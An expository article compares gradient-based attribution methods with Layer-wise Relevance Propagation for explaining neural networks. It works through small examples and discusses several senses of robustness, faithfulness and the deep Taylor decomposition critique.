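# Graph propagation and gradients as ways to explain neural networks: which gives more robust attributions?

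## Attribution, gradients and what it means for an explanation to be robust

An attribution is a set of scores indicating how much each input or internal component of a neural network contributed to one of its outputs. For an image classifier, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the pixels. For a language model, they may cover the words of a prompt or parts of the network itself. Developers use attributions mainly for checking and debugging, such as finding out whether a classifier that labels an image "boat" relied on the boat or on the water around it.

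One family of methods computes these scores from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes. Another passes the output backward through the network's computations, using chosen local rules to divide it at each step. The main method of this kind is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). Proponents of propagation hold that it gives more robust scores. In *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning*, Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues (2024) argue that LRP can deliver a robust explanation from a single forward and backward pass because the analyst controls the rule at each layer. This claim is hard to assess because "robust" has at least five meanings in the literature, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

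### A network as a computation graph

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its computation graph has a node for each intermediate value and a directed edge from each value to every value that depends directly on it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. The network takes two non-negative inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns the larger of the two. Three hidden neurons do the work:

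h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

f = 0.5·h₁ + 0.5·h₂ + 0.5·h₃

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the hidden neurons take the values 1, 0 and 5, and the output is 0.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 3. The graph has six nodes: two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output.

### The gradient and gradient × input

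The gradient of f at a given input is the list of its partial derivatives, ∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂ and so on. Each one is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient by working backward through the graph. It multiplies the slopes along each path from the output to an input and adds the products.

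In the example at (3, 2), x₁ reaches the output through h₁ and h₃, each with slope 0.5. The neuron h₂ is off and contributes nothing, so the total is 1. For x₂, the slopes are −0.5 through h₁ and 0.5 through h₃, which sum to 0. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), which is correct because a small change in the smaller number does not affect the maximum.

The usual argument for treating gradients as an explanation starts from linear models, where practitioners judge importance by the coefficients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network. Montavon and colleagues point out, however, that scores based on the gradient alone break down the local variation of the output but don't explain its value. For a car detector, such scores show what would make the picture more or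 less of a car, rather than what makes it a car now.

Gradient × input addresses this by multiplying each derivative by the value of the input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, this gives wᵢxᵢ, the part of the sum that comes from input i. In the small network it gives (3 × 1, 2 × 0) = (3, 0), and the scores add up to the output. Montavon and colleagues show that this is always true in ReLU networks without biases, the constants that a neuron may add to its weighted sum. With biases, the total can differ from the output.

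The multiplication also has side effects. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value zero always gets a score of zero. If zero stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave the ball blank, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. Some of the sharpness of these maps may also come from the image itself, because an edge in the image reappears in the product even where the gradient has no edge.

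### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A more serious failure concerns gradients and gradient × input alike. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network of one neuron:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A network with a single input x outputs 0 at x = 0. The output rises linearly to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient × input attribution is also 0, even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation, where a feature has a large overall effect but small changes to it have no effect.

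Integrated Gradients (IG) is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose. The analyst chooses a baseline input b that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from b to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

For the saturated neuron, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

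IG scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. To see why, let g(α) be the output at the point b + α(x − b). By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(b), and integrating the sum term by term gives the IG scores. A computer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found 50 gradient evaluations more than enough to come within 5% of the exact value. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a typical range of 20 to 300 evaluations and note that a single evaluation with a baseline of zero gives gradient × input.

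The scores depend on the baseline, sometimes completely. Sarpong and Commey consider f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG assigns 1/2 to each input. From the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct for their baselines, and the network itself provides no basis for choosing between them.

### SmoothGrad and direct interventions

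Gradient maps of image classifiers tend to look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem unrelated to the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives of these networks fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the input. To check, they added noise to an image, too faint for a person to notice, and tracked one pixel's derivatives along the line between the two versions. The classifier labelled every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly.

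Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, since no one has a correct map to compare them with. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the gradients over the noisy copies estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, which is f averaged over the noise. SmoothGrad therefore explains a slightly different function from f. This result does not hold for some versions of the method, which average the absolute values of the gradients.

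Leave-one-out removal replaces one input with a neutral value, such as zero, and scores that input by the resulting drop in the output. Activation patching replaces the value of a component inside the network with the value it has on another input, then measures the change in output. Both methods measure effects directly, while the gradient only estimates them. But they need at least one run of the network for every part tested, so estimates that need less compute are attractive for large models.

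The table gives these scores for the saturated neuron and for the maximum network at two nearly identical inputs. Each of those inputs consists of two nearly equal numbers, and the output is 2.01 for both.

| Score | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | Maximum at (2.01, 2) | Maximum at (2, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient × input | 0 | (2.01, 0) | (0, 2.01) |
| IG, baseline zero | 1 | (2.01, 0) | (0, 2.01) |
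| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.02 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) |
| Leave-one-out, input set to zero | 1 | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |

IG solves the saturation problem, but on the maximum network it still shifts all the credit from one input to the other between the two near-ties. SmoothGrad's attributions barely change between the near-ties, but it gives the saturated input almost nothing, because only about 2% of the noisy copies land on the sloping part of the function. Leave-one-out is also stable, but its scores are close to zero for both inputs of the maximum network, because removing either one hardly changes the output while the other remains.

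### Five senses of "robust"

Most authors who call an attribution robust mean that it has some form of stability, meaning that it changes little when the input changes little. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) require similar inputs to have similar explanations, because an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant near it. But this definition of stability does not specify what kind of change counts.

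The change may be natural, such as a small shift of the object or the step from one video frame to the next. Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input image of a digit classifier and tracked how much of the total attribution score fell in each quarter of the image. The classifier's output varied relatively little as the digit moved, but the scores from gradient-based methods varied strongly.

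Resistance to noise is a related property that concerns random disturbances instead of natural shifts. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to handwritten digits, the classifier's confidence hardly changed, but the maps from several methods changed considerably. Such tests measure typical behaviour. They can miss rare directions of disturbance that change a map a great deal, because an image with tens of thousands of pixels can be disturbed in a very large number of directions.

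Resistance to perturbations chosen to alter the map is a stricter standard, because a tester or attacker searches for the small change that most damages the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran such a search on a ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, and found an altered photograph of a bull mastiff that a person could hardly tell from the original. The network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 on one and 0.7307 on the other, but the two gradient maps were remarkably different. *Robust Explainability*, a 2021 tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, distinguishes this weakness from the better-known one in which a small perturbation changes the prediction itself. The two may still share a cause. According to work the tutorial reviews, the fault lies with the network's jagged decision boundaries and not with the attribution methods. If so, a better attribution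 method can help only to a limited extent, or has to smooth over irregularities that the network really has.

Two networks are equivalent if they return the same output for every input. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives equivalent networks the same attribution for the same input. For example, the earlier network with three hidden neurons and the two-neuron network ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) both compute the maximum of two non-negative numbers. Their gradients are the same wherever they exist, because a derivative depends only on the function. A method that follows the computation graph is not guaranteed to give both networks the same attribution.

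Finally, gradients become less reliable as networks grow deeper. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), describes shattered gradients, where the gradient of a deep network comes to resemble white noise from one input point to the next. In ReLU networks, the number of places where the gradient jumps can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of layers. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to the image classifier VGG-16, and the gradient for the output "barbell" changed much faster than the output itself. This noise carries over to any explanation that relies on the gradient at a single point.

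Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, also ask whether scores stay consistent when two features carry the same information, when developers retrain the model, and when the data drift over time. The five senses above matter most for comparing gradients with propagation, and a method can be robust in one sense but not in another. The plain gradient, for example, is fully robust across equivalent networks but handles noise and depth poorly.

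### Measuring stability

To put a number on stability, Montavon and colleagues look for the strongest variation of the explanation anywhere in the input domain. Writing R(x) for the list of scores at input x, the measure is

max over all pairs x ≠ x′ of ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The numerator is the distance between two attributions, and the denominator is the distance between the two inputs. Montavon and colleagues sum the absolute differences between the attribution scores and use Euclidean distance for the inputs.

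The two near-ties in the table, (2.01, 2) and (2, 2.01), are about 0.014 apart. Their gradient × input scores differ by 2.01 in each position, or 4.02 in total, so the ratio of score difference to input distance is about 284. This ratio grows without limit as the inputs move closer, and is already about 28,000 at (2.0001, 2) and (2, 2.0001). For SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5, it is about 1.6 at both distances.

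A Lipschitz bound is a stronger condition on an attribution than continuity. An attribution is continuous if its change shrinks to zero as the change in the input does. It satisfies a Lipschitz bound if there is a fixed number L such that the scores never change by more than L times the distance between the inputs. A score equal to √x, for example, is continuous at zero but has no Lipschitz bound there, because the ratio of its change to the change in x grows without limit near zero. The ratio is 100 between 0 and 0.0001, and 1,000 between 0 and 0.000001. Even a Lipschitz bound is of little practical use if L is very large. A continuous method can therefore still produce maps that differ widely between inputs no one can tell apart.

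Whether IG is continuous depends on the network and the baseline. Gil-Fuster and colleagues list IG as continuous and gradient × input as not continuous, but in the maximum network with a zero baseline, the two methods give identical scores and both jump. With that baseline, the scores match in any ReLU network without biases, because the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so averaging along the line changes nothing. Moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the IG scores for the two near-ties to (1.01, 0) and about (0.99, 0.02), which removes the jump.

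Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer a local version of the ratio, which compares x only with its close neighbours. They argue that there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs. Finding the neighbour that gives the largest ratio is a hard search problem, and they allowed most methods 200 evaluations per input. A limited search can miss that neighbour, so its result may understate the true ratio. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compare pairs of real examples from the test set.

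The ratio also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score in a map by 100 divides the ratio by 100 without changing how the heatmap looks. In the example above, the plain gradient has a ratio of about 141, half that of gradient × input, because the inputs are close to 2. Comparisons between methods mean little unless the tester first puts the maps on a common scale.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a robustness bound for one gradient method, SmoothGrad, by showing that it satisfies a Lipschitz condition. The bound loosens as the network's largest gradient grows, tightens as the noise σ increases, and does not depend on the number of inputs. A test that compares propagation only with the raw gradient compares it with the weakest gradient method.

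### Stability and faithfulness

A method that returns the same map for every input explains nothing, but it counts as robust. Its stability ratio is zero, the best possible value. Noise and attacks don't change the map, equivalent networks get the same one, and greater depth doesn't make it worse.

The constant map lacks faithfulness, the agreement between an attribution's scores and what happens to the output when someone alters the scored parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful, relative to a particular model, family of interventions and tolerance, if its scores predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. The definition also requires that the model's training covered the altered states. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned years earlier that when a tester blacks out pixels, the output may fall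 because the network was never trained on such images.

Sengupta and colleagues measured how far each method's scores drifted under small perturbations, and the R² (the share of variation a model accounts for) of predictions made from its highest-ranked features. The constant map was perfectly stable, with a drift of zero, but its R² was −0.0002. Gradient × input had a drift of 0.136 and an R² of 0.87. A feature can predict the target without the network using it, so predictive value does not establish faithfulness, but a method with no predictive value clearly provides little information. In a separate test on small photographs, they found that IG maps were very stable under noise. However, the maps concentrated on edges, and removing pixels in the order of their scores did not steadily reduce the output.

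A subtler version of the constant map divides the output equally among all the inputs. Gil-Fuster and colleagues observe that the resulting scores add up to the output, are continuous whenever the network is, and are the same for equivalent networks. These scores still fail to pick out the features that contribute most. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a trade-off for collections of models trained on data in which some features are interchangeable, so that half of the models rely more on one feature of a pair and half on the other. A ranking that stays fixed across all the models can match a given model's own order for that pair at most half the time.

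The gradient's jump between the two near-ties in the maximum network is accurate. At (2.01, 2) a tiny change in x₁ changes the output and a tiny change in x₂ does not, and at (2, 2.01) the reverse is true. SmoothGrad's nearly even split is steadier because it describes the neighbourhood rather than the point. Smilkov and colleagues allow that speckled maps from real classifiers may also be faithful descriptions of what the network does. For Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including the erratic ones, but someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the aspects that the model uses consistently. For that second purpose, the explanation may have to be steadier than the model.

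Gil-Fuster and colleagues classify gradient × input as implementation invariant but not continuous, and LRP as the reverse. By this classification, each method has a form of robustness that the other lacks, and neither property guarantees faithfulness. Does propagation by local rules do better than the gradient, and in which sense?

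## Passing relevance backward through the network, layer by layer

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation treats the output of a network as an amount to divide among the inputs. The amount that reaches a node on the way back is that node's relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method for neural networks and for an older kind of image classifier that counts local visual features. The algorithm has five steps:

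1. Run the network forward on the input and store every activation.
2. Set the relevance of the output node to the value of the output, f(x).
3. Divide the relevance Rₖ of each node k among the nodes that feed it, using a propagation rule. The share that goes to node j is Rⱼ←ₖ.
4. Add up the shares that arrive at each node j to get its relevance, Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 one layer further down, until the relevance reaches the inputs.

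If the shares leaving each node add up to that node's relevance, the total is the same at every layer, and the input scores add up to f(x). This property is called conservation. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare it to electric current, which obeys the same law at every junction and therefore across the whole circuit.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints rather than by a formula, so many different algorithms qualify. Even dividing the output equally among all the inputs conserves relevance. For a linear classifier, they construct another rule that conserves relevance, dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. This rule gives every input the same sign as the output, including inputs that pushed the other way. The content of an LRP explanation therefore comes from the propagation rule.

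### The basic rule on a small network

In the forward pass, node j adds aⱼwⱼₖ to the sum at node k, where aⱼ is the activation of j and wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Rⱼ←ₖ = (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ, where zₖ is the sum of everything that enters node k

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

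h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₂ − x₁)

f = h₁ + 2h₂

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden neurons take the values 3 and 1, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. The backward pass starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. The two hidden neurons contributed 3 and 2 to it, so their relevances are 3 and 2, which add up to 5.

At h₁, the inputs contributed 2 and 1 to a sum of 3. The neuron's relevance is also 3, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 1. At h₂, the contributions were −2 and 3, with a sum of 1. Its relevance of 2 is twice that sum, so x₁ gets −4 and x₂ gets 6. The totals are −2 for x₁ and 7 for x₂, which again add up to 5. These scores equal gradient × input, as LRP-0 scores always do in a ReLU network without biases.

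If a neuron has a bias and zₖ includes it, the bias receives a share of the relevance. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs then receive Rₖ · (1 − bₖ/zₖ) in total, so a positive bias absorbs relevance and a negative one adds some. The analyst can leave the bias's share with the bias or spread it over the inputs.

The split at h₂ also shows a weakness of LRP-0. The neuron had a relevance of 2 but passed on −4 and 6, because its inputs nearly cancelled. As the sum of the inputs approaches zero, the scores passed on become larger relative to the neuron's own relevance. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.67, h₂ is only 0.01 and its relevance is 0.02, yet it passes on −4 and 4.02. A neuron that adds almost nothing to the output can have a large effect on the scores.

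### Rules for cancellation and small denominators

The ε-rule, also from Bach and colleagues, adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zₖ. With ε = 1, the nearly inactive h₂ passes on about −0.04 and 0.04. Negative contributions keep their negative scores, but relevance is not fully conserved, because ε absorbs part of it, or almost all of it if ε is very large.

Samek and colleagues describe the γ-rule, which adds γ times the positive part of each weight to that weight before dividing relevance among a neuron's inputs. Negative contributions still count, but they count less as γ grows. The extra positive terms also keep the denominator of an active neuron well away from zero, and the rule conserves all relevance when there are no biases.

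The αβ-rule avoids cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately, so each denominator contains terms of one sign only. It divides α · Rₖ among the positive contributions and −β · Rₖ among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. (Bach and colleagues use the opposite sign for β, so in their paper α + β = 1.) But a neuron such as h₁ has no negative contributions to receive the −β part, so with α = 2 and β = 1 it passes on twice the relevance it had, unless the analyst makes an exception for it.

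Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions. Under this rule, no input can get a negative score if the output is positive. The γ-rule approaches this rule as γ grows.

In the table, w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a weight. The last column shows how each rule passes back h₂'s relevance of 2 at the original input, where x₁ contributed −2 and x₂ contributed 3.

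| Rule | Fraction of Rₖ that goes to node j | Shares of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ | −4 and 6 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ ± ε) | −2 and 3, with 1 absorbed |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) | −1 and 3 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | α · aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ − β · aⱼwⱼₖ⁻ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁻ | −2 and 4 |
| Positive-only | aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ | 0 and 2 |

A full pass with the positive-only rule starts as before, with 3 for h₁ and 2 for h₂, because both neurons contribute positively to the output. h₁ passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, and h₂ passes all of its 2 to x₂. The scores are therefore 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, and the total is 5 at every layer.

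The two rules thus disagree about whether x₁ raises or lowers the output, and conservation doesn't show which is right because both satisfy it. Setting x₁ to zero raises the output from 5 to 7, which matches the LRP-0 score of −2 and contradicts the positive-only rule. But setting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2, which matches the positive-only score of 3. LRP-0 overshoots with a score of 7, more than the whole output, because it extends the current slope of h₂ below zero, where the ReLU would have cut it off.

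With the γ-rule, the score of x₁ is 2 − 4/(1 + 3γ). It rises from −2 at γ = 0 to nearly 2 for large γ and changes sign at γ = 1/3, so the analyst's choice of γ can determine the sign of a score.

In practice, analysts choose a rule for each layer by trial and error. Montavon and colleagues report that the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. They advise using few fully connected layers, because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons there. Pooling layers, which merge the values of neighbouring neurons, need their own rules. For max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value, Bach and colleagues assign all the relevance to the neuron with that value. Montavon and colleagues prefer to divide it in proportion to the activations, so that the scores don't jump when a different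 neuron has the largest value.

### Four lines of code

Most of these rules need only four operations per layer. For the positive-only rule, Montavon and colleagues write them as follows:

1. zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺, a forward pass through the layer with its negative weights and its biases set to zero
2. sₖ = Rₖ / zₖ, the relevance per unit of contribution
3. cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺sₖ, a backward pass through the same layer
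4. Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, the relevance of the lower node

In the small network, the hidden relevances are (3, 2). The first step gives z = (3, 3), since x₁ no longer enters h₂. The second gives s = (1, 2/3). The third gives c₁ = 1 · 1 = 1 and c₂ = 1 · 1 + 3 · 2/3 = 3. Multiplying by the inputs gives 2 · 1 = 2 and 1 · 3 = 3, as before.

LRP is fast because its first and third operations are the ones software libraries already use to run a layer and compute its gradient. Samek and colleagues produced 204 LRP explanations per second for VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients that needed 25 evaluations per image.

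### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive them from Taylor's theorem. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus the slope there times the distance from that point. If the reference is a root point x̃, where f(x̃) = 0, the first-order terms divide the output among the inputs:

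Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ (at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Applying this to a whole network works badly. The search for a nearby root is slow and can fail, and Bach and colleagues note that the nearest root may look the same as the original image to a person, so the difference between them explains nothing. The formula also leaves out higher-order terms, which can be large. Montavon and colleagues trained a network with 400 hidden neurons on pairs of handwritten digits, to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3 and zero if neither was. When they expanded the whole network around a nearby root, the scores did not account for a large fraction of the output. Their alternative, deep Taylor decomposition, expands one neuron at a time, and its scores added up to the output.

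The derivation begins by assuming that the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a coefficient, Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where cₖ is positive and constant. Relevance then behaves like the output of a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are all multiplied by cₖ:

Rₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖcₖ + bₖcₖ)

The next step is to find a root point for this relevance neuron, where Rₖ is zero, and to read the shares from the first-order terms. For h₂ in the small network, the coefficient is 2 and the relevance neuron is max(0, 6x₂ − 2x₁), which equals 2 at (2, 1). One way to reach a root is to shrink only the inputs with positive weights. Keeping x₁ at 2 and lowering x₂ to 2/3 brings the relevance to zero. The term for x₂ is 6 · (1 − 2/3) = 2, and the term for x₁ is zero because x₁ has not changed. The positive-only rule gives the same shares.

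Other root points give other rules. Expanding at the origin, which is also a root of h₂, gives −4 and 6, the LRP-0 shares. Expanding at (1.5, 0.5) gives −1 and 3, the shares from the γ-rule with γ = 1. The root closest to the input, (2.1, 0.7), gives 0.2 and 1.8. Montavon and colleagues use the closest root to derive a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, and they recommend it for inputs that can take any real value. For hidden layers they recommend the positive-only rule, because its root point never contains negative activations, which a ReLU layer could not produce.

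Each neuron also has its own root. With the positive-only rule, the root is (0, 0) for h₁ and (2, 2/3) for h₂. Unlike Integrated Gradients, LRP therefore doesn't compare the input with a single baseline.

To continue to the layer below, the relevance there must again be an activation times a positive and nearly constant coefficient. Under the positive-only rule, the coefficient is

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · (aₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺) · cₖ

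This is positive if the coefficients above it are. Montavon and colleagues argue in the tutorial that it is also roughly constant, because aⱼ affects it only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect. Wider layers dilute it more. In the small network, the coefficient of x₂ is 7 − 2x₁/x₂, which is 3 at (2, 1). Raising x₂ by 10% raises the coefficient by 12%, so with only two neurons per layer it is far from constant. The argument is more plausible for layers with hundreds of neurons, but it gives no bound on the error.

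The derivation also requires biases that are zero or negative. Many trained networks have positive biases. For CaffeNet and GoogleNet, Montavon and colleagues treated these as extra neurons that could absorb relevance.

### What the critique leaves standing

Advocates of LRP have cited this theory as a reason to trust the method. A 2022 overview lists among LRP's advantages a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf (2022) quote this claim in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* and test whether the theory can support it.

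Sixt and Landgraf's first objection concerns where the root points lie. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each region. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Otherwise, the gradient at the root may be almost unrelated to the gradient at the input, and the error is unbounded. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region in which a root is valid. Deep networks have very many small regions, so the method still has the problem that led its inventors to avoid expanding the whole network.

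The usual rules include no check that their root points are valid. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points explicitly for a random network with three layers of ten neurons and 1,000 random inputs. All four rules they tried put some root points in a different region from the input. Some root points produced the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two could not explain that output. The network was untrained, but one counterexample refutes a general guarantee.

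A second objection applies even if all the roots are valid. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient × input, with the distance from the root in place of the input. The explanation is then no more stable than the gradient. If the roots move with the input, the scores also depend on how fast they move. The theory does not limit that rate, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

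The propagation rules are still valid, because conservation follows from dividing each node's relevance into shares and doesn't need Taylor's theorem. The derivation for a single neuron is also still valid. The roots in the example above are all legitimate, and each rule corresponds to a choice of reference point, although the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Extending the derivation to a whole network is not guaranteed to work, because it assumes a constant coefficient. That assumption may hold approximately in a given network, but it has to be checked there. Any claim that LRP is robust or faithful must therefore rest on how specific rules behave in specific networks, not on the derivation.

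### Following relevance along whole paths

An input's score is the sum of the relevance that reaches it along different paths, so it can hide positive and negative amounts that partly cancel. In the small network, LRP-0 gives x₁ a score of −2, the sum of 2 through h₁ and −4 through h₂. The relevance of each path from the output to an input is the output multiplied by the fraction passed on at each step. Analysts can keep these amounts separate instead of adding them at the nodes.

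*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) passes relevance backward through graph neural networks. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes, or a sentence with its words linked by grammar. At each layer, every node combines its own values with those of its neighbours, so the same edges are used in every layer and their effects multiply. Scoring each word or edge separately can't show joint effects, such as "not" and "good" mattering as a pair, or two edges mattering only together.

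GNN-LRP assigns relevance to walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes in the input graph, one for the input and one for each layer, so a walk through a two-layer network lists three nodes. It may stay at the same node from one layer to the next. To compute a walk's relevance, GNN-LRP runs an ordinary LRP pass with the γ-rule, but after each step back toward the input, it keeps only the relevance at the next node of the walk. The relevance that remains at the input is the relevance of that walk. Skipping this filtering at one layer sums the relevance of the walks through all the nodes of that layer, and skipping it everywhere except at the input gives the usual node scores.

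The number of walks grows quickly with the number of layers. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) counts M^(L+1) possible sequences for M nodes and L layers, or 160,000 for 20 nodes and three layers, although many have zero relevance in a sparse graph. The original method needs a separate pass for each walk. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds the most relevant walks in polynomial rather than exponential time. The search is exact for paths through individual neurons and approximate for walks through whole nodes, and it works for any feed-forward network.

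Schnake and colleagues tested the explanations by changing the graph. In one test they added nodes to an empty graph in the order given by the explanation and averaged the network's output along the way, so a higher score is better. In the other they removed the nodes that should matter least and averaged the change in the output, so a lower score is better. They compared GNN-LRP with its γ = 0 version, which uses gradient × input at each step. On VGG-16, with the image treated as a grid of nodes, GNN-LRP scored 14.04 on the first test, against 12.03 for the gradient version and 7.90 for a random order. On the second it scored 6.05, against 7.78 for the gradient version and 11.47 for a random order.

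The advantage did not hold on every network. On a network that classifies sentence sentiment, GNNExplainer, which uses optimisation to search for the edges that matter most, scored 20.23 on the first test and GNN-LRP scored 20.05. On a network that predicts molecular properties, the architecture allowed only LRP-0, so the propagation and gradient versions were identical.

Schnake and colleagues describe GNN-LRP as more robust than its gradient version, but both tests measure faithfulness, not stability. They base the robustness claim on the gradient version's noisier maps and on gradient shattering in deep networks. They also justify the method by deep Taylor decomposition, including the assumption of a nearly constant coefficient. Sixt and Landgraf's objections therefore apply to that justification too, although the test results do not depend on it.

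## When propagation is the gradient and when it is not

Backpropagation and LRP both work backward through the computation graph. At each step, backpropagation multiplies by a local derivative, while LRP multiplies by a fraction that its propagation rule sets. In some networks these factors are equivalent, and the two methods give identical scores.

### The chain rule as a sum over paths

In a network of weighted sums and activation functions such as ReLU, the chain rule that backpropagation uses takes this form:

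∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths of (product of the weights) × (product of the slopes of the activation functions)

In the earlier network f = h₁ + 2h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(3x₂ − x₁), both neurons are active at (2, 1), so both ReLUs have slope 1. Multiplying the weights along each path from x₁ gives 1 through h₁ and −1 · 2 = −2 through h₂, which add up to −1. For x₂, the products are 1 and 3 · 2 = 6, which add up to 7. Multiplying these sums by the inputs gives −2 and 7, the same scores as LRP-0.

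The match holds in any ReLU network without biases, and the proof works backward from the output. The output's relevance is f, which equals f times its derivative with respect to itself. Now suppose that every node k in some layer has the relevance Rₖ = aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ. LRP-0 then gives each node j in the layer below

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ / zₖ) · ∂f/∂aₖ

For a ReLU neuron, aₖ/zₖ and the slope are both 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is off. The sum on the right is therefore the chain rule for ∂f/∂aⱼ, and Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives gradient × input.

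The proof also holds with biases, as long as zₖ includes the bias and the bias keeps its share. If the analyst spreads that share over the inputs instead, the two methods differ.

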